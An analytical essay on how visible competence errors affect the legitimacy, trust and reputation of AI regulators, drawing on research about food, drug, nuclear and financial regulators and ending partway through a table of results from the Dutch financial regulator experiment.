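# How visible competence failures affect the legitimacy of AI regulators

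## Legitimacy, trust and reputation: what a regulator can lose

A regulator is a public body that writes or enforces rules for an industry. It works only if most people and firms go along with its decisions even when those decisions are against their interests. That acceptance rests on what political scientists call legitimacy, the belief that a body has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions even when they dislike them. A regulator can put that belief at risk through a visible competence failure, a mistake that outsiders can see and that they blame on a lack of skill or care. Regulators of food, medicines and banks have a long record of such mistakes. The bodies that govern artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly only a few years old, but they have begun to make them too. South Africa's government, for instance, withdrew a draft national AI policy because of errors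 in the document.

Some people who hear of such a mistake will think less of the regulator but still obey it. Some will want a different body to do the job, possibly with stricter rules. Others will decide that the state should not regulate a technology it does not understand. A poll that measures only "confidence in the regulator" cannot distinguish these reactions, so it helps to separate four things a regulator can lose: legitimacy, trust, reputation and support. Nearly all the research on them is about fields other than AI.

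### Legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience supports it out of self-interest, moral legitimacy when the audience approves of it by some standard of right and wrong, and cognitive legitimacy when it is familiar enough to make sense to people and be taken for granted. In all three cases, observers judge how acceptable or appropriate the organisation is by the norms and beliefs of their society, as *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* (Siraz et al., 2022) restates Suchman's definition. A tax office has a great deal of cognitive legitimacy, while an AI regulator that opened two years ago has very little, which is one reason to be cautious about applying findings about old agencies to new ones.

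The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimate power as power that people believe to be legitimate, and most social scientists adopted his definition. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Weber's definition implies that the powerful can create legitimacy through good publicity, and that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. Beetham proposed three conditions instead: the powerful must gain and use power according to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled must justify those rules, and the ruled must show their consent through actions such as voting or signing an agreement. A summary table in GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists a term for each failure. A breach of the rules is illegitimacy, a gap between the rules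 and shared beliefs is a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent is delegitimation.

A competence failure is a legitimacy deficit because it bears on Beetham's condition about shared beliefs, which requires, among other things, that the rules bring people with suitable qualities into office. One blunder is weak evidence that the rules fail to do this, but repeated blunders suggest that they are putting the wrong people in office. An agency that makes an honest mistake has usually broken no rule about who may hold power, and nobody has yet withdrawn consent.

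Beetham also thought that asking people whether they find a power legitimate was the wrong way to judge whether it is. In Beetham's example, the British electoral system lost legitimacy as its results diverged from the votes cast, before the public acknowledged it. By the same reasoning, a regulator may have lost legitimacy well before its first public error, which only reveals the loss. This objection applies to most research on regulators, which does ask people. *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* (Rimkutė and Mazepus, 2025) uses the belief-based definition, as do most experiments of this kind, because a survey can measure a belief. Such studies can detect a change in opinion after an error, but they cannot settle whether the agency deserved its earlier standing.

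*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that legitimacy in modern democracies has two main sources. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which decisions respond to what the governed want. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, in which policies solve common problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, including its accountability, transparency and openness to consultation.

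A regulator is not elected, so its legitimacy depends more on its results and procedures than a parliament's does. A minister who blunders can still point to an election result, but an expert agency that blunders undermines the main reason for having it. Scharpf noted that agencies' independence is rather weakly protected, since ordinary legislation can revoke it if their choices keep conflicting with the concerns of political majorities. Agencies also need more legitimacy to impose rules that interfere with life, liberty or property, such as one that keeps a profitable AI model off the market, than to impose rules that nobody minds.

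### Trust

Mayer et al. (1995), whose model most later work on trust uses, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. They traced trust to perceptions of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a person may trust an agency to test software but not to run a public consultation. A competence failure bears on this perception. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. Each can vary without the others, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

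In the model, cooperation does not prove trust, because people also cooperate when they fear punishment. A developer that files its safety reports on time may simply want to avoid a fine. Some people are also more willing than others to trust a party they know nothing about, and most citizens know nothing about a new agency. Mayer et al. were writing about pairs such as a manager and an employee, who learn about each other through contact, while a citizen who has never dealt with the agency has far less information about it.

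People can trust a body that has no legitimacy as a regulator. In an invented example, university engineers test AI models at a laboratory called the Northgate Institute. Its results have held up for years, it takes no money from developers, and newspapers, firms and ministers rely on its reports. One day it orders a company to withdraw a model. Most people believe the model is dangerous because Northgate found that it was, but most also think the company is entitled to ignore the order, since no parliament gave Northgate the power to issue one.

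The Model Licensing Office has the opposite problem. Parliament created it by statute, ministers appoint its head under published rules, and firms can appeal against its decisions in court. But it is short of skilled staff and has twice approved models that should have failed its own tests. Firms and citizens accept that its orders bind them, but would not rely on its approval without a second opinion. Northgate would lose most of its standing after a public blunder, while the Licensing Office could survive the same blunder with its authority largely intact, at least for a while.

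Trust and legitimacy are harder to separate in survey answers. Rimkutė and Mazepus treat trust as part of legitimacy and measure the two together, with one question each on whether the agency reached its decision reasonably, whether respondents accept the decision, and whether they trust the agency. Answers to the three questions were very closely related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.91). Either the public does not distinguish much between trust and legitimacy, or these questions do not capture the distinction. In both cases, a fall in "legitimacy" in such a study may be partly a fall in trust.

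### Reputation

One person can trust a regulator or consider it legitimate, but a regulator's reputation is spread over many observers. Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. An AI regulator's audiences include the public, the firms it supervises, politicians and outside researchers, and they can see the same event differently. For example, a flawed benchmark may infuriate a minister but barely concern engineers.

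Reputation in this line of work has four dimensions:

- performative: whether the agency gets results
- moral: whether it protects people and behaves decently
- procedural: whether it follows the law and its own rules
- technical: whether it has the scientific and professional skill for the job

A competence failure threatens the technical and performative dimensions of an agency's reputation, which are hard to separate in practice. Rimkutė and Mazepus cite a validation study of reputation measures, on the European Chemicals Agency, that could not distinguish the two. They also cite earlier theory that a strong reputation can deflect political oversight and hide regulatory failures for some time. If so, mistakes may take longest to come to light at agencies with strong reputations, which also have the most to lose.

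### Specific and diffuse support

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of what the authorities have lately done, from diffuse support, which is a standing commitment to the system. He described diffuse support as a "reservoir of goodwill" that lets people stay loyal to institutions even when a decision angers them. In AI governance, specific support would be approval of how a regulator handled one model or incident, and diffuse support would be a settled view that public bodies ought to regulate AI at all. On Easton's account, a single error should reduce specific support but leave diffuse support mostly intact.

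Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested this with a German panel that questioned the same people in 29 waves between October 2016 and October 2024. They followed eight attitudes, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Diffuse attitudes were steadier than specific ones, but all eight fitted a single underlying scale. That fits the political scientist Pippa Norris's description of support as a continuum better than Easton's division of it into two separate kinds. Changes in specific support did not reliably precede changes in diffuse support. A change in almost any attitude predicted later changes in the others, in the same direction.

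Menzner and Schweizer found only weak evidence for Easton's reservoir of goodwill. If goodwill acts as a buffer, people who have been dissatisfied for a long time should react more strongly to new disappointment, but the panel showed only modest signs of this, for a few outcomes. It covers one country and its national government, whose chancellor is widely known, so the findings may not apply to a regulator. Still, supporters of AI regulation cannot assume that goodwill towards the idea will absorb disappointment with the agency.

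### Who oversees AI, and who can compel

As of December 2026, only some of the bodies that oversee AI can compel developers to act. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models (those, like the models behind ChatGPT, that serve many uses) through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on other AI products and uses, and can also impose penalties. The United States has no single federal AI regulator. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them. However, the department has export-control powers, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue AI firms that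 deceive consumers. Some states also have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and publishes research but has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

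These bodies therefore stand to lose different things. The Commission needs legitimacy so that firms and citizens will accept orders they dislike. The UK institute gives no orders. It depends on developers voluntarily handing over their models and on ministers believing its reports, so doubts about its ability would hurt it directly, even if nobody questioned its right to exist.

### The argument, step by step

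The worry that a public blunder could set back AI regulation is really a chain of claims, with a fork at the end:

- (1) A visible error lowers the regulator's perceived competence.
- (2) Lower perceived competence lowers its legitimacy.
- (3a) Lower legitimacy reduces support for the oversight regime, meaning the whole set of rules and bodies that govern AI in a place.
- (3b) Lower legitimacy moves support towards an independent technical body, meaning an expert organisation that tests, investigates or advises, and whose appointments and budget ministers and industry do not control.

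Evidence could count against each premise. Premise 1 fails if people who have just learned of an error give the agency's ability as high a rating as people who have not. It also fails if the error changes only their view of the agency's honesty, since the public can interpret the same mistake as incompetence or as bad faith. Premise 2 fails if ratings of ability fall but people remain as willing to accept the agency's decisions, as might happen with the Model Licensing Office. A group that has stopped believing in the regulator's right to decide but wants AI regulated as much as before would count against 3a. A group that has lost the same belief would count against 3b if it picks an independent body no more often than anyone else when a survey also offers a court, a ministry or no regulator.

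3a and 3b can both be true in one population, even though they seem to conflict. Someone who already doubted that governments could handle AI may take the error as confirmation and give up on regulation, while someone who fears the technology may conclude that the job matters too much to leave to this agency. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 people, an error turns 80 supporters of regulation against it and 80 former sceptics into supporters of an independent inspectorate. Total support would not change, so a poll that reported only the total would suggest that the error had no effect. Researchers have to look at who changed their minds and ask about the type of body separately from the amount of regulation.

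Public support for AI regulation may depend partly on trust in government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in government were more likely to favour both slowing AI development and banning some systems. But this is a correlation, and trust in government generally is not the same as the legitimacy of one agency.

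The effect of an error also shrinks at each step from perceived competence to legitimacy to support for the regime. Suppose, for illustration, that an error lowers perceived competence by half a point on a seven-point scale, that each point of competence lost lowers legitimacy by a third of a point, and that each point of legitimacy lost lowers support by a third of a point. Support then falls by about a twentieth of a point, which most surveys would miss. A larger drop would suggest that the error also reduces support in some other way, for instance by persuading people that nobody can regulate AI well.

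### Competence or fair procedure

Premise 2 assumes that people accept authority in part because it is good at its job. The best-known research on acceptance gives more weight to procedural justice. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues have long argued that people accept an authority when it decides fairly, which means that it hears them out, applies its rules evenly and treats them with respect. In a review of work on policing, Tyler et al. (2015) conclude that legitimacy develops from the fair exercise of authority when officers deal with the public. The competing "instrumental" view is that the police earn legitimacy by controlling crime. Surveys of New Yorkers have tested both views by comparing judgments of fair procedure with judgments of police performance, the risk of getting caught and how fairly the police distribute their services. The surveys found that fair procedure was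 the main source of legitimacy among both white and minority residents.

This finding may not transfer neatly to AI regulators. If it held everywhere, premise 2 would be weak, and a regulator that erred but treated everyone fairly would keep most of its authority. But people meet police officers and can judge how an officer treats them, while hardly any citizen will ever deal with the AI Office. The policing research is probably a better guide to how developers that deal with the Office will respond than to how the public will. The surveys also record opinions of fairness and respect at the same time, and residents who already respect the police may describe them as fair for that reason.

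The experiment by Rimkutė and Mazepus comes closer to the case of a distant expert agency. In June 2022 they gave 1,476 Dutch adults a short text about the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and its assessment of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Each person read one of six versions, assigned at random. Half of the versions described EFSA's expertise: its reliance on scientific experts, high-quality data and rigorous methods. Separately, the versions described EFSA's reputation as good, as bad or not at all. Respondents then answered the three questions on legitimacy, on a scale from 1 to 7.

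| Average legitimacy score | No reputation given | Good reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description of expertise | 4.03 | 4.28 | 2.74 |
| Description of expertise | 4.74 | 4.74 | 3.72 |

The description of expertise raised legitimacy in every column, which favours premise 2. A bad reputation lowered legitimacy by 1.29 points without the description and by 1.02 points with it, while the gains from a good reputation were too small to distinguish from chance. Even when its scientists' expertise was described, an agency with a bad reputation scored below one about which respondents had read neither praise nor blame.

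None of these figures measures the effect of a competence failure. The bad reputation combined weak results, poor adherence to legal procedure and low moral standing, and the researchers deliberately left out technical skill, so part of the 1.29 points may be a reaction to unfairness or bad character. The description of expertise is more relevant, but it shows what an agency gains when people hear about its skill, and it may not lose the same amount when they stop believing in that skill. The description also covered how EFSA works, which a reader could take as a sign of careful and fair procedure. No one in the experiment read about a particular mistake.

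The bad reputation lowered ratings of EFSA most among people with no view on glyphosate, by 1.34 points, compared with 1.01 among opponents of the weedkiller and 0.53 among its supporters. Of all respondents, 67% disagreed that they were very familiar with the agency beforehand. AI regulators are probably no better known to the public, so a few sentences of bad news, or a few about their scientists, may change opinions of them just as easily.

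## What one visible error shows about competence

Premise 1 of the argument is that a visible error lowers a regulator's perceived competence, and often it should. If an agency's staff misread a test and clear a dangerous product, the public has learned something about the staff's competence. But capable agencies make mistakes too, and outsiders see only some of them. How much one error should count depends mainly on how often a capable agency would make the same error.

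### Which mistakes count

A visible competence failure is a mistake that outsiders can see and blame on a lack of skill or care, whether or not it reduces trust. By contrast, Gillespie and Daly's *Repairing Trust in Public Sector Agencies* defines a trust violation as an incident that substantially reduces people's trust in an organisation. That definition suits a review of how agencies regain trust, but using it to test premise 1 would settle the question in advance, because an error that left trust intact would not count as a violation.

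People see a different motive behind an integrity failure than behind a competence failure. Gillespie and Daly explain that people tend to blame incompetence on things that can change, such as tiredness or low effort, and dishonesty on lasting character. This would explain why organisations find it harder to repair trust after dishonesty. One affair can involve both kinds of failure. Robodebt, an automated system run by Australia's Department of Human Services, wrongly and unlawfully claimed debts from thousands of people on welfare. The wrong sums alone might have passed for incompetence, but political and agency leaders had early warnings, dismissed their critics as politically motivated, and kept the programme going until an inquiry found it illegal.

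It can be hard to tell an error from a disputed policy choice, in which an agency does what it meant to do and other people think it wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab for sale with no clinical evidence that it effectively treats the disease, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Members of Congress looked into whether the agency had come to serve the industry it supervises ("regulatory capture"), while the FDA defended its decision. Depending on whom one believes, the approval was a blunder, a breach of integrity or a defensible judgment about how much evidence to demand.

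A shortage of staff is also different from a lack of skill. A former insider writes in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* that the FDA has lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts. If its reviews get slower or worse, the remaining reviewers may be as able as ever, and the blame belongs to whoever cut the jobs. An error that nobody notices doesn't affect perceived competence, however much harm it does.

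Suppose an AI safety agency publishes a report on chatbots that give medical advice. The measurements are right and the conclusions hold up, but six of the forty references are to articles that do not exist. This is a competence failure, of care more than of technical skill, and it is visible because any journalist can look up a reference in a minute, while few readers can repeat the measurements. It is weak evidence about the agency's ability to test models and fairly good evidence about how it checks its documents. If the staff had knowingly padded the list, it would be an integrity failure.

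The same agency makes an over-regulation error if its engineer misreads a test score and it therefore refuses to license a model that helps pharmacists check prescriptions. The developer knows about the error at once but has a financial interest in complaining, and the pharmacists never find out what they missed. If the engineer read the score correctly and the agency refused because the law requires a wide safety margin, the refusal doesn't show incompetence, and the complaint is really about the law.

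Suppose the agency clears a model that later helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers. Everyone can see the harm from this under-regulation error, but the harm doesn't prove that the agency was careless. Even if each model it clears has only a 1% chance of causing serious harm, it is more likely than not that at least one of the first hundred will do so. To judge whether the decision was incompetent, outsiders need to know whether a careful tester could have found the danger with the methods available at the time.

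Outsiders can see that an agency missed a deadline, but not why. If it promises a decision by June and delivers it in October, parliament may have funded twelve testers when the work needed forty, or a manager may have lost track of the file. The definition of a visible competence failure depends on what outsiders believe, so the delay counts as one if they blame the manager, even if they are wrong.

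A final example is an agency that publishes the wrong safety score for a model because an analyst swapped two columns in a spreadsheet. A colleague notices and replaces the file overnight without telling anyone. Public opinion of the agency doesn't change until a reporter compares the two versions. The agency then has to answer for both the careless mistake and the dishonest silence, and the silence will probably damage its reputation more. Gillespie and Daly note that when a guilty organisation denies responsibility, people invariably treat the denial as another violation.

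### Why outsiders see some errors and not others

A regulator's successes are mostly things that did not happen. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic's observation that bad news about an organisation usually comes as a specific incident, such as an accident or the discovery of an error, while good performance is hard to tie to any event. In Slovic's example, it is unclear how many positive events to count when a nuclear power plant runs safely for a day.

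A correct refusal becomes visible only when somebody else makes the opposite choice. The FDA officer Frances Kelsey refused to allow thalidomide onto the American market. Companies sold it in Europe and Australia, where it caused irreversible birth defects in thousands of children. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, called Kelsey's refusal the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation. If every other country had also refused the drug, her decision would have been just as good, but hardly anyone would remember it.

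Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals harm different people. The introduction to *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's (2007) book on the FDA, describes citizens who use hazardous or ineffective drugs that the agency approved, and others who suffer or die while waiting for one that might work. The statistical names for these errors are confusing. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) calls the approval of a bad product a Type I error, while Kaivanto (2025), writing about AI regulation, uses the same label for wrongly blocking an innovation. The terms "under-regulation" and "over-regulation" avoid this problem.

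Carpenter and Ting give prominent examples of both approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that patients who took it had twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that Vioxx had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Critics of the FDA point to its late approval of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic estimated that the delay of a single beta-blocker caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Both figures are contested, and Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted the one for beta-blockers. But the families of people who died after taking Vioxx knew which drug they had taken and could sue or testify, while nobody can identify the patients whom an unavailable drug would have saved.

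Henry Miller, a critic of the FDA who once worked there, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* that this difference shapes how regulators behave, because a wrongful approval exposes them to attacks from the media and patient groups and to congressional investigations. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website opposed to the agency's methods, repeats Miller's story of a supervisor who agreed that the data on a drug were compelling but would not approve it quickly because of how that would look if anything went wrong. This is one anecdote from an opponent, but an agency can reduce its visible errors by refusing more approvals, so having few visible errors does not prove good judgment.

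A legal deadline can make delay visible too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and in return required it to decide on applications by fixed deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Carpenter and two colleagues compared approval dates with later safety problems. Between 1993 and 2004, a new drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely as others to leave the market later, and two to seven times as likely to receive the most severe kind of warning label. The researchers looked for signs that these drugs had been riskier from the start, such as being the first of their class, and found none.

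Carpenter argues that missing a deadline damages the FDA's reputation because investors and patient groups begin to complain as soon as the deadline approaches. If that is right, reviewers avoided a small failure that everyone would have noticed immediately, but in doing so caused larger ones that took years to appear. An AI regulator with a statutory deadline and too few testers would face the same temptation.

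Even when the public sees an error of excessive caution, it may not mind. Eiser and White asked people how eight different events at a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. The events differed in whether there was a real danger, whether the managers had judged that there was, and whether they had been open about it. Being right made little difference. The average change in trust was -0.19 for correct judgments and -0.39 for incorrect ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Openness and caution mattered much more. When the managers shut down the plant and warned residents, then found that the warning system was faulty, trust rose by more than it did when they caught and reported a real danger. The only heavy loss of trust came when managers had missed a danger and concealed it. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, call the gain from an open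 false alarm the "False Alarm Effect".

Eiser and White found the same pattern when they asked about other risks, including the licensing of new drugs. By analogy, people might think better of an AI regulator that wrongly blocked a harmless model and promptly admitted it. But the questions measured overall trust, so participants may have thought the managers less able but more concerned for the public. The researchers also tested only single events, and warned that people would be less tolerant of several false alarms in a row. A false alarm at a power plant does little harm to the neighbours, whereas the developer of a blocked AI model has lawyers and a publicity budget, and the model may have satisfied users in another country. Errors of over-regulation are therefore probably easier to see in AI than in medicine.

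### How far one error should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. In an example with invented figures, 800 of 1,000 regulators are competent, so someone who knows nothing else about one of them should give it a 0.8 probability of being competent. Competent regulators make a visible error in 10% of years, and incompetent ones in 40%.

In one year, 80 of the 800 competent regulators err in public, and so do 80 of the 200 incompetent ones. Anyone who hears that a regulator has erred knows that it is among these 160, half of which are competent. The belief should therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.5. In symbols, with C for "competent" and E for "visible error":

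P(C | E) = (0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2) = 0.5

The ratio between the two error rates does all the work. An incompetent regulator is four times as likely to err, so an error divides the odds that the regulator is competent by four, from 4 to 1 down to even. A second error divides them by four again, which leaves a probability of 0.2. Other assumptions give different results:

| Invented case | Visible errors per year, competent | Visible errors per year, incompetent | Belief before | Belief after |
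|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 10% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Second error | 10% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| First error, when incompetent bodies conceal half of theirs | 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| First error, of a kind that competent bodies rarely make | 1% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.29 |

When incompetent regulators conceal errors, a visible error is weaker evidence of incompetence, because a smaller share of visible errors comes from them. If they hid three quarters of their errors and competent regulators hid none, both kinds would err visibly in 10% of years, and neither a visible error nor a year without one would be evidence about a regulator's competence. This assumes that the error came to light without anyone exposing a cover-up, which would be a different kind of evidence.

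One error does the most damage in the last row of the table, although the figures don't measure how much harm the error caused. Checking that a reference exists is easy, so a well-run office rarely gets it wrong, whereas even the best testers will sometimes fail to predict how a new model will behave with millions of users. False references could therefore be better evidence that an agency is badly run than its failure to catch a dangerous model, though they would be weak evidence about the skill of its engineers.

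A second error counts in full as evidence of incompetence only if it is independent of the first. Six false references from the same careless contractor are closer to one error than to six. Errors are also weaker evidence if the agency has since replaced the people or methods responsible.

The error rates also depend on what firms submit. In Carpenter and Ting's mathematical model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and chooses whether to run another test, submit the product or give up. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those that fall just short of its standard. When development is short, the regulator wrongly approves more products from firms that can test cheaply, which tend to be the large, old ones. It is more suspicious of an early submission from a firm for which testing is expensive, because such a firm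 has a motive to skip tests if its product is poor. After long development, the pattern reverses. Carpenter and Ting found support for these predictions in 25 years of FDA decisions. A regulator that suddenly makes more errors may therefore be as capable as before but receiving different applications.

### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

With the invented figures from the first row of the table, a year without a visible error should raise an observer's confidence that a regulator is competent from 0.80 to only 0.86. A year with a visible error should lower it to 0.50, and it then takes four years without one to bring it back above 0.80. Errors are rarer than clean years, so each carries more information, and even an unbiased observer would lose confidence in a regulator faster than they regained it.

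In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic named this imbalance the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and colleagues showed people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant, some favourable ("good records are kept") and some not, and asked how each would change their trust. Eiser and White re-analysed the answers, on a scale from -7 to +7, and found an average change of -4.73 for the bad news and +3.07 for the good.

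Slovic's explanation was that people pay more attention to negative information and give it more weight. Psychologists call this negativity bias and have found it in many areas of life. In a large review, Baumeister and co-authors (2001) concluded that bad events outweigh good ones of equal size, though many good events can overcome a single bad one. A regulator with a long record might therefore survive an error that a new one would not.

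In 1987, the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston gave a reason to expect a milder reaction to incompetence. Honest people rarely steal, so a single theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. But able people sometimes fail because they are tired or unlucky, while people without ability seldom succeed at something hard. A failure is therefore weaker evidence about ability than a bad act is about morality, and an impressive success is strong evidence of ability. Suppose a competent regulator has a 10% chance each year of finding a hidden danger in a model that every other tester had passed, and an incompetent one has a 1% chance. By Bayes' rule, one such finding would raise an observer's belief that the regulator is competent from 0.5 to 0.91.

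This account is compatible with much of Slovic's data. The statements that destroyed the most trust included falsified records, a cover-up and an official who lied to the government, all of which are failures of integrity. But they also included drunken employees and the lack of a proper emergency plan, so the asymmetry is not only about honesty. The principle is best established for scandals that combine bad character with bad management, and it may well overstate how much trust an honest blunder destroys.

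Another objection is that Slovic asked about nuclear power, which many people already disliked, so they may have believed the bad news more readily because it matched their views. Eiser and White described six good and six bad events to participants, and said they had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect in the nuclear version, while good news had more effect in the pharmaceutical version. The results for food additives were similar. Bad news had the larger effect for colourings, among people who disliked them, but good news tended to have the larger effect for vitamins.

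Bayes' rule would not produce these reversals if everyone agreed about the error rates. With the rates in the example, an admirer who began at 0.95 should drop by 0.12 after an error and gain less than 0.02 from a clean year, so even admirers should react more to bad news than to good news. They sometimes do not, which suggests that they interpret the news differently, for instance by dismissing an error as an exception or doubting that it happened.

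*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) tested both explanations in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear opinions, for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news. In two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich and colleagues, 2002) likewise found that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered.

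The result for the undecided matters most for AI regulators. Few people know these agencies, so most of the public probably belongs to this group, in which the asymmetry survives. People with strong views on AI itself may instead use any error to confirm those views. All of this evidence comes from questionnaires about imagined events, mostly at companies. An experiment with the Dutch financial regulator is closer to the case of an agency that makes an error.

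Actual events may change opinions less. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and a person's attitude before the accident was still a good predictor of their attitude after it.

How a regulator can win back trust also depends on whether the news is about a general policy or a single event. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, predicted that bad news would outweigh good news less for general policies than for specific events. In their second study, as summarised by Eiser and White, a good policy changed trust by 1.69 points on a scale from -3 to +3 and a bad policy by 1.68, so the effects were almost equal. For single events, good news changed trust by 0.83 points and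 bad news by 1.55. An agency that has published false references would probably gain more trust by requiring a second person to check every document than by publicising one excellent report.

Bad impressions may also last because people avoid those they think badly of, and so never get the experience that would correct a mistaken impression, as Denrell (2005) points out in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*. This effect doesn't depend on how people weigh news. A citizen who has decided that an agency is incompetent, for example, stops reading its reports. Denrell adds that bad first impressions are more likely to change among people who meet often, so an AI developer that has to deal with the agency every month would notice an improvement long before the public did.

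### When a loss of trust is deserved

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, an attitude people take towards someone, from trustworthiness, a quality of the person or body they rely on. On this view, people should trust those who are trustworthy and no one else, so it makes no sense to aim for more trust in general. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), a chapter in a philosophical handbook, defines trustworthiness partly as a readiness to treat the fact that someone is counting on you to do something as a compelling reason to do it. A regulator can have this readiness even if nobody trusts it. It also needs the skill to carry out its good intentions.

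A loss of trust is deserved if the regulator was less trustworthy than people believed, but it can be reasonable even when it isn't deserved. Of the 160 imaginary regulators that erred in public, 80 were competent. People who know only about the error are right to lower their opinion of all 160, though the 80 competent ones are as good as they were the year before. Another 120 regulators were incompetent but made no visible error that year, and people thought slightly better of them.

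Some losses of legitimacy are unreasonable. Voters are wrong to blame testers for a delay that parliament caused by refusing to fund them, and their blame may lead to further budget cuts. It is also a mistake to think worse of an agency because it publishes its errors while others hide theirs, though this is hard to avoid because people can only react to errors they know about. Requiring every regulator to publish its errors would remove the advantage of secrecy and make each published error better evidence of incompetence.

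In other cases, trust should have fallen earlier, for instance when an agency lost its best engineers years before its first public error. A fall in trust that looks out of proportion to that error may then only reflect how much competence the agency had already lost.

To tell these cases apart, outsiders need to know how many decisions an agency has made and how many were wrong. For their work on deadlines, Carpenter and colleagues had the approval times of all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and a public record of which ones later caused trouble. Most AI regulators are only a few years old and have made few decisions. Nobody yet knows how often a competent AI regulator errs, so anyone who judges one by its first public mistake has to guess that rate.

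## What experiments find when a regulator errs and replies

Researchers can measure how much an error changes opinions of a regulator by asking people, which is easier than determining how much it should change them. A few research teams have studied what people think of finance, food, data protection and energy regulators after bad news about them, and some have also tested whether the regulator's reply changes those opinions. None of their experiments involved an AI regulator.

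### A real error at the Dutch financial regulator

In 2014 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) investigated interest rate swaps, complicated contracts between banks and small or medium-sized firms. It announced that the banks had to review the contracts and compensate the firms, and that it would supervise the review. In December 2015, less than a month before the deadline, the AFM admitted that the banks had made serious mistakes and that its own supervision had not been rigorous enough. The banks could not finish the review, and the firms did not get their compensation. Outside investigators then wrote a highly critical report on the AFM's work, and the AFM responded to it with a press release and a press conference on 29 June 2016.

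For *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018) knew the date of the press release in advance, so they could measure opinion before and after the news. They surveyed 819 members of a consumer panel on 24 June, and 564 of them answered the same questions again on 1 July, two days after the release.

The researchers had divided the 564 participants at random into five groups of 112 or 113. A control group read nothing before the second survey. Another group read the AFM's press release. The other three groups each read an article about the affair, one from the financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, one from *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one from the news website Nu.nl. The headline in *De Telegraaf* translates as "Comedy of errors at AFM". In both surveys, participants rated the AFM from 1 to 5 on nine statements,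 three each about its competence (such as "The AFM is capable"), benevolence and integrity.

Perceived competence fell by 0.22 points in the control group, by 0.26 among people who read the press release, and by about 0.5 among people who read any of the articles. The control group's ratings fell because 60 of its 113 members had already come across the news on their own. Subtracting the control group's change from the others leaves the effect of each text:

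| Change in rating, net of the control group | Press release | *Het Financieele Dagblad* | *De Telegraaf* | Nu.nl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | -0.03 | -0.30 | -0.25 | -0.28 |
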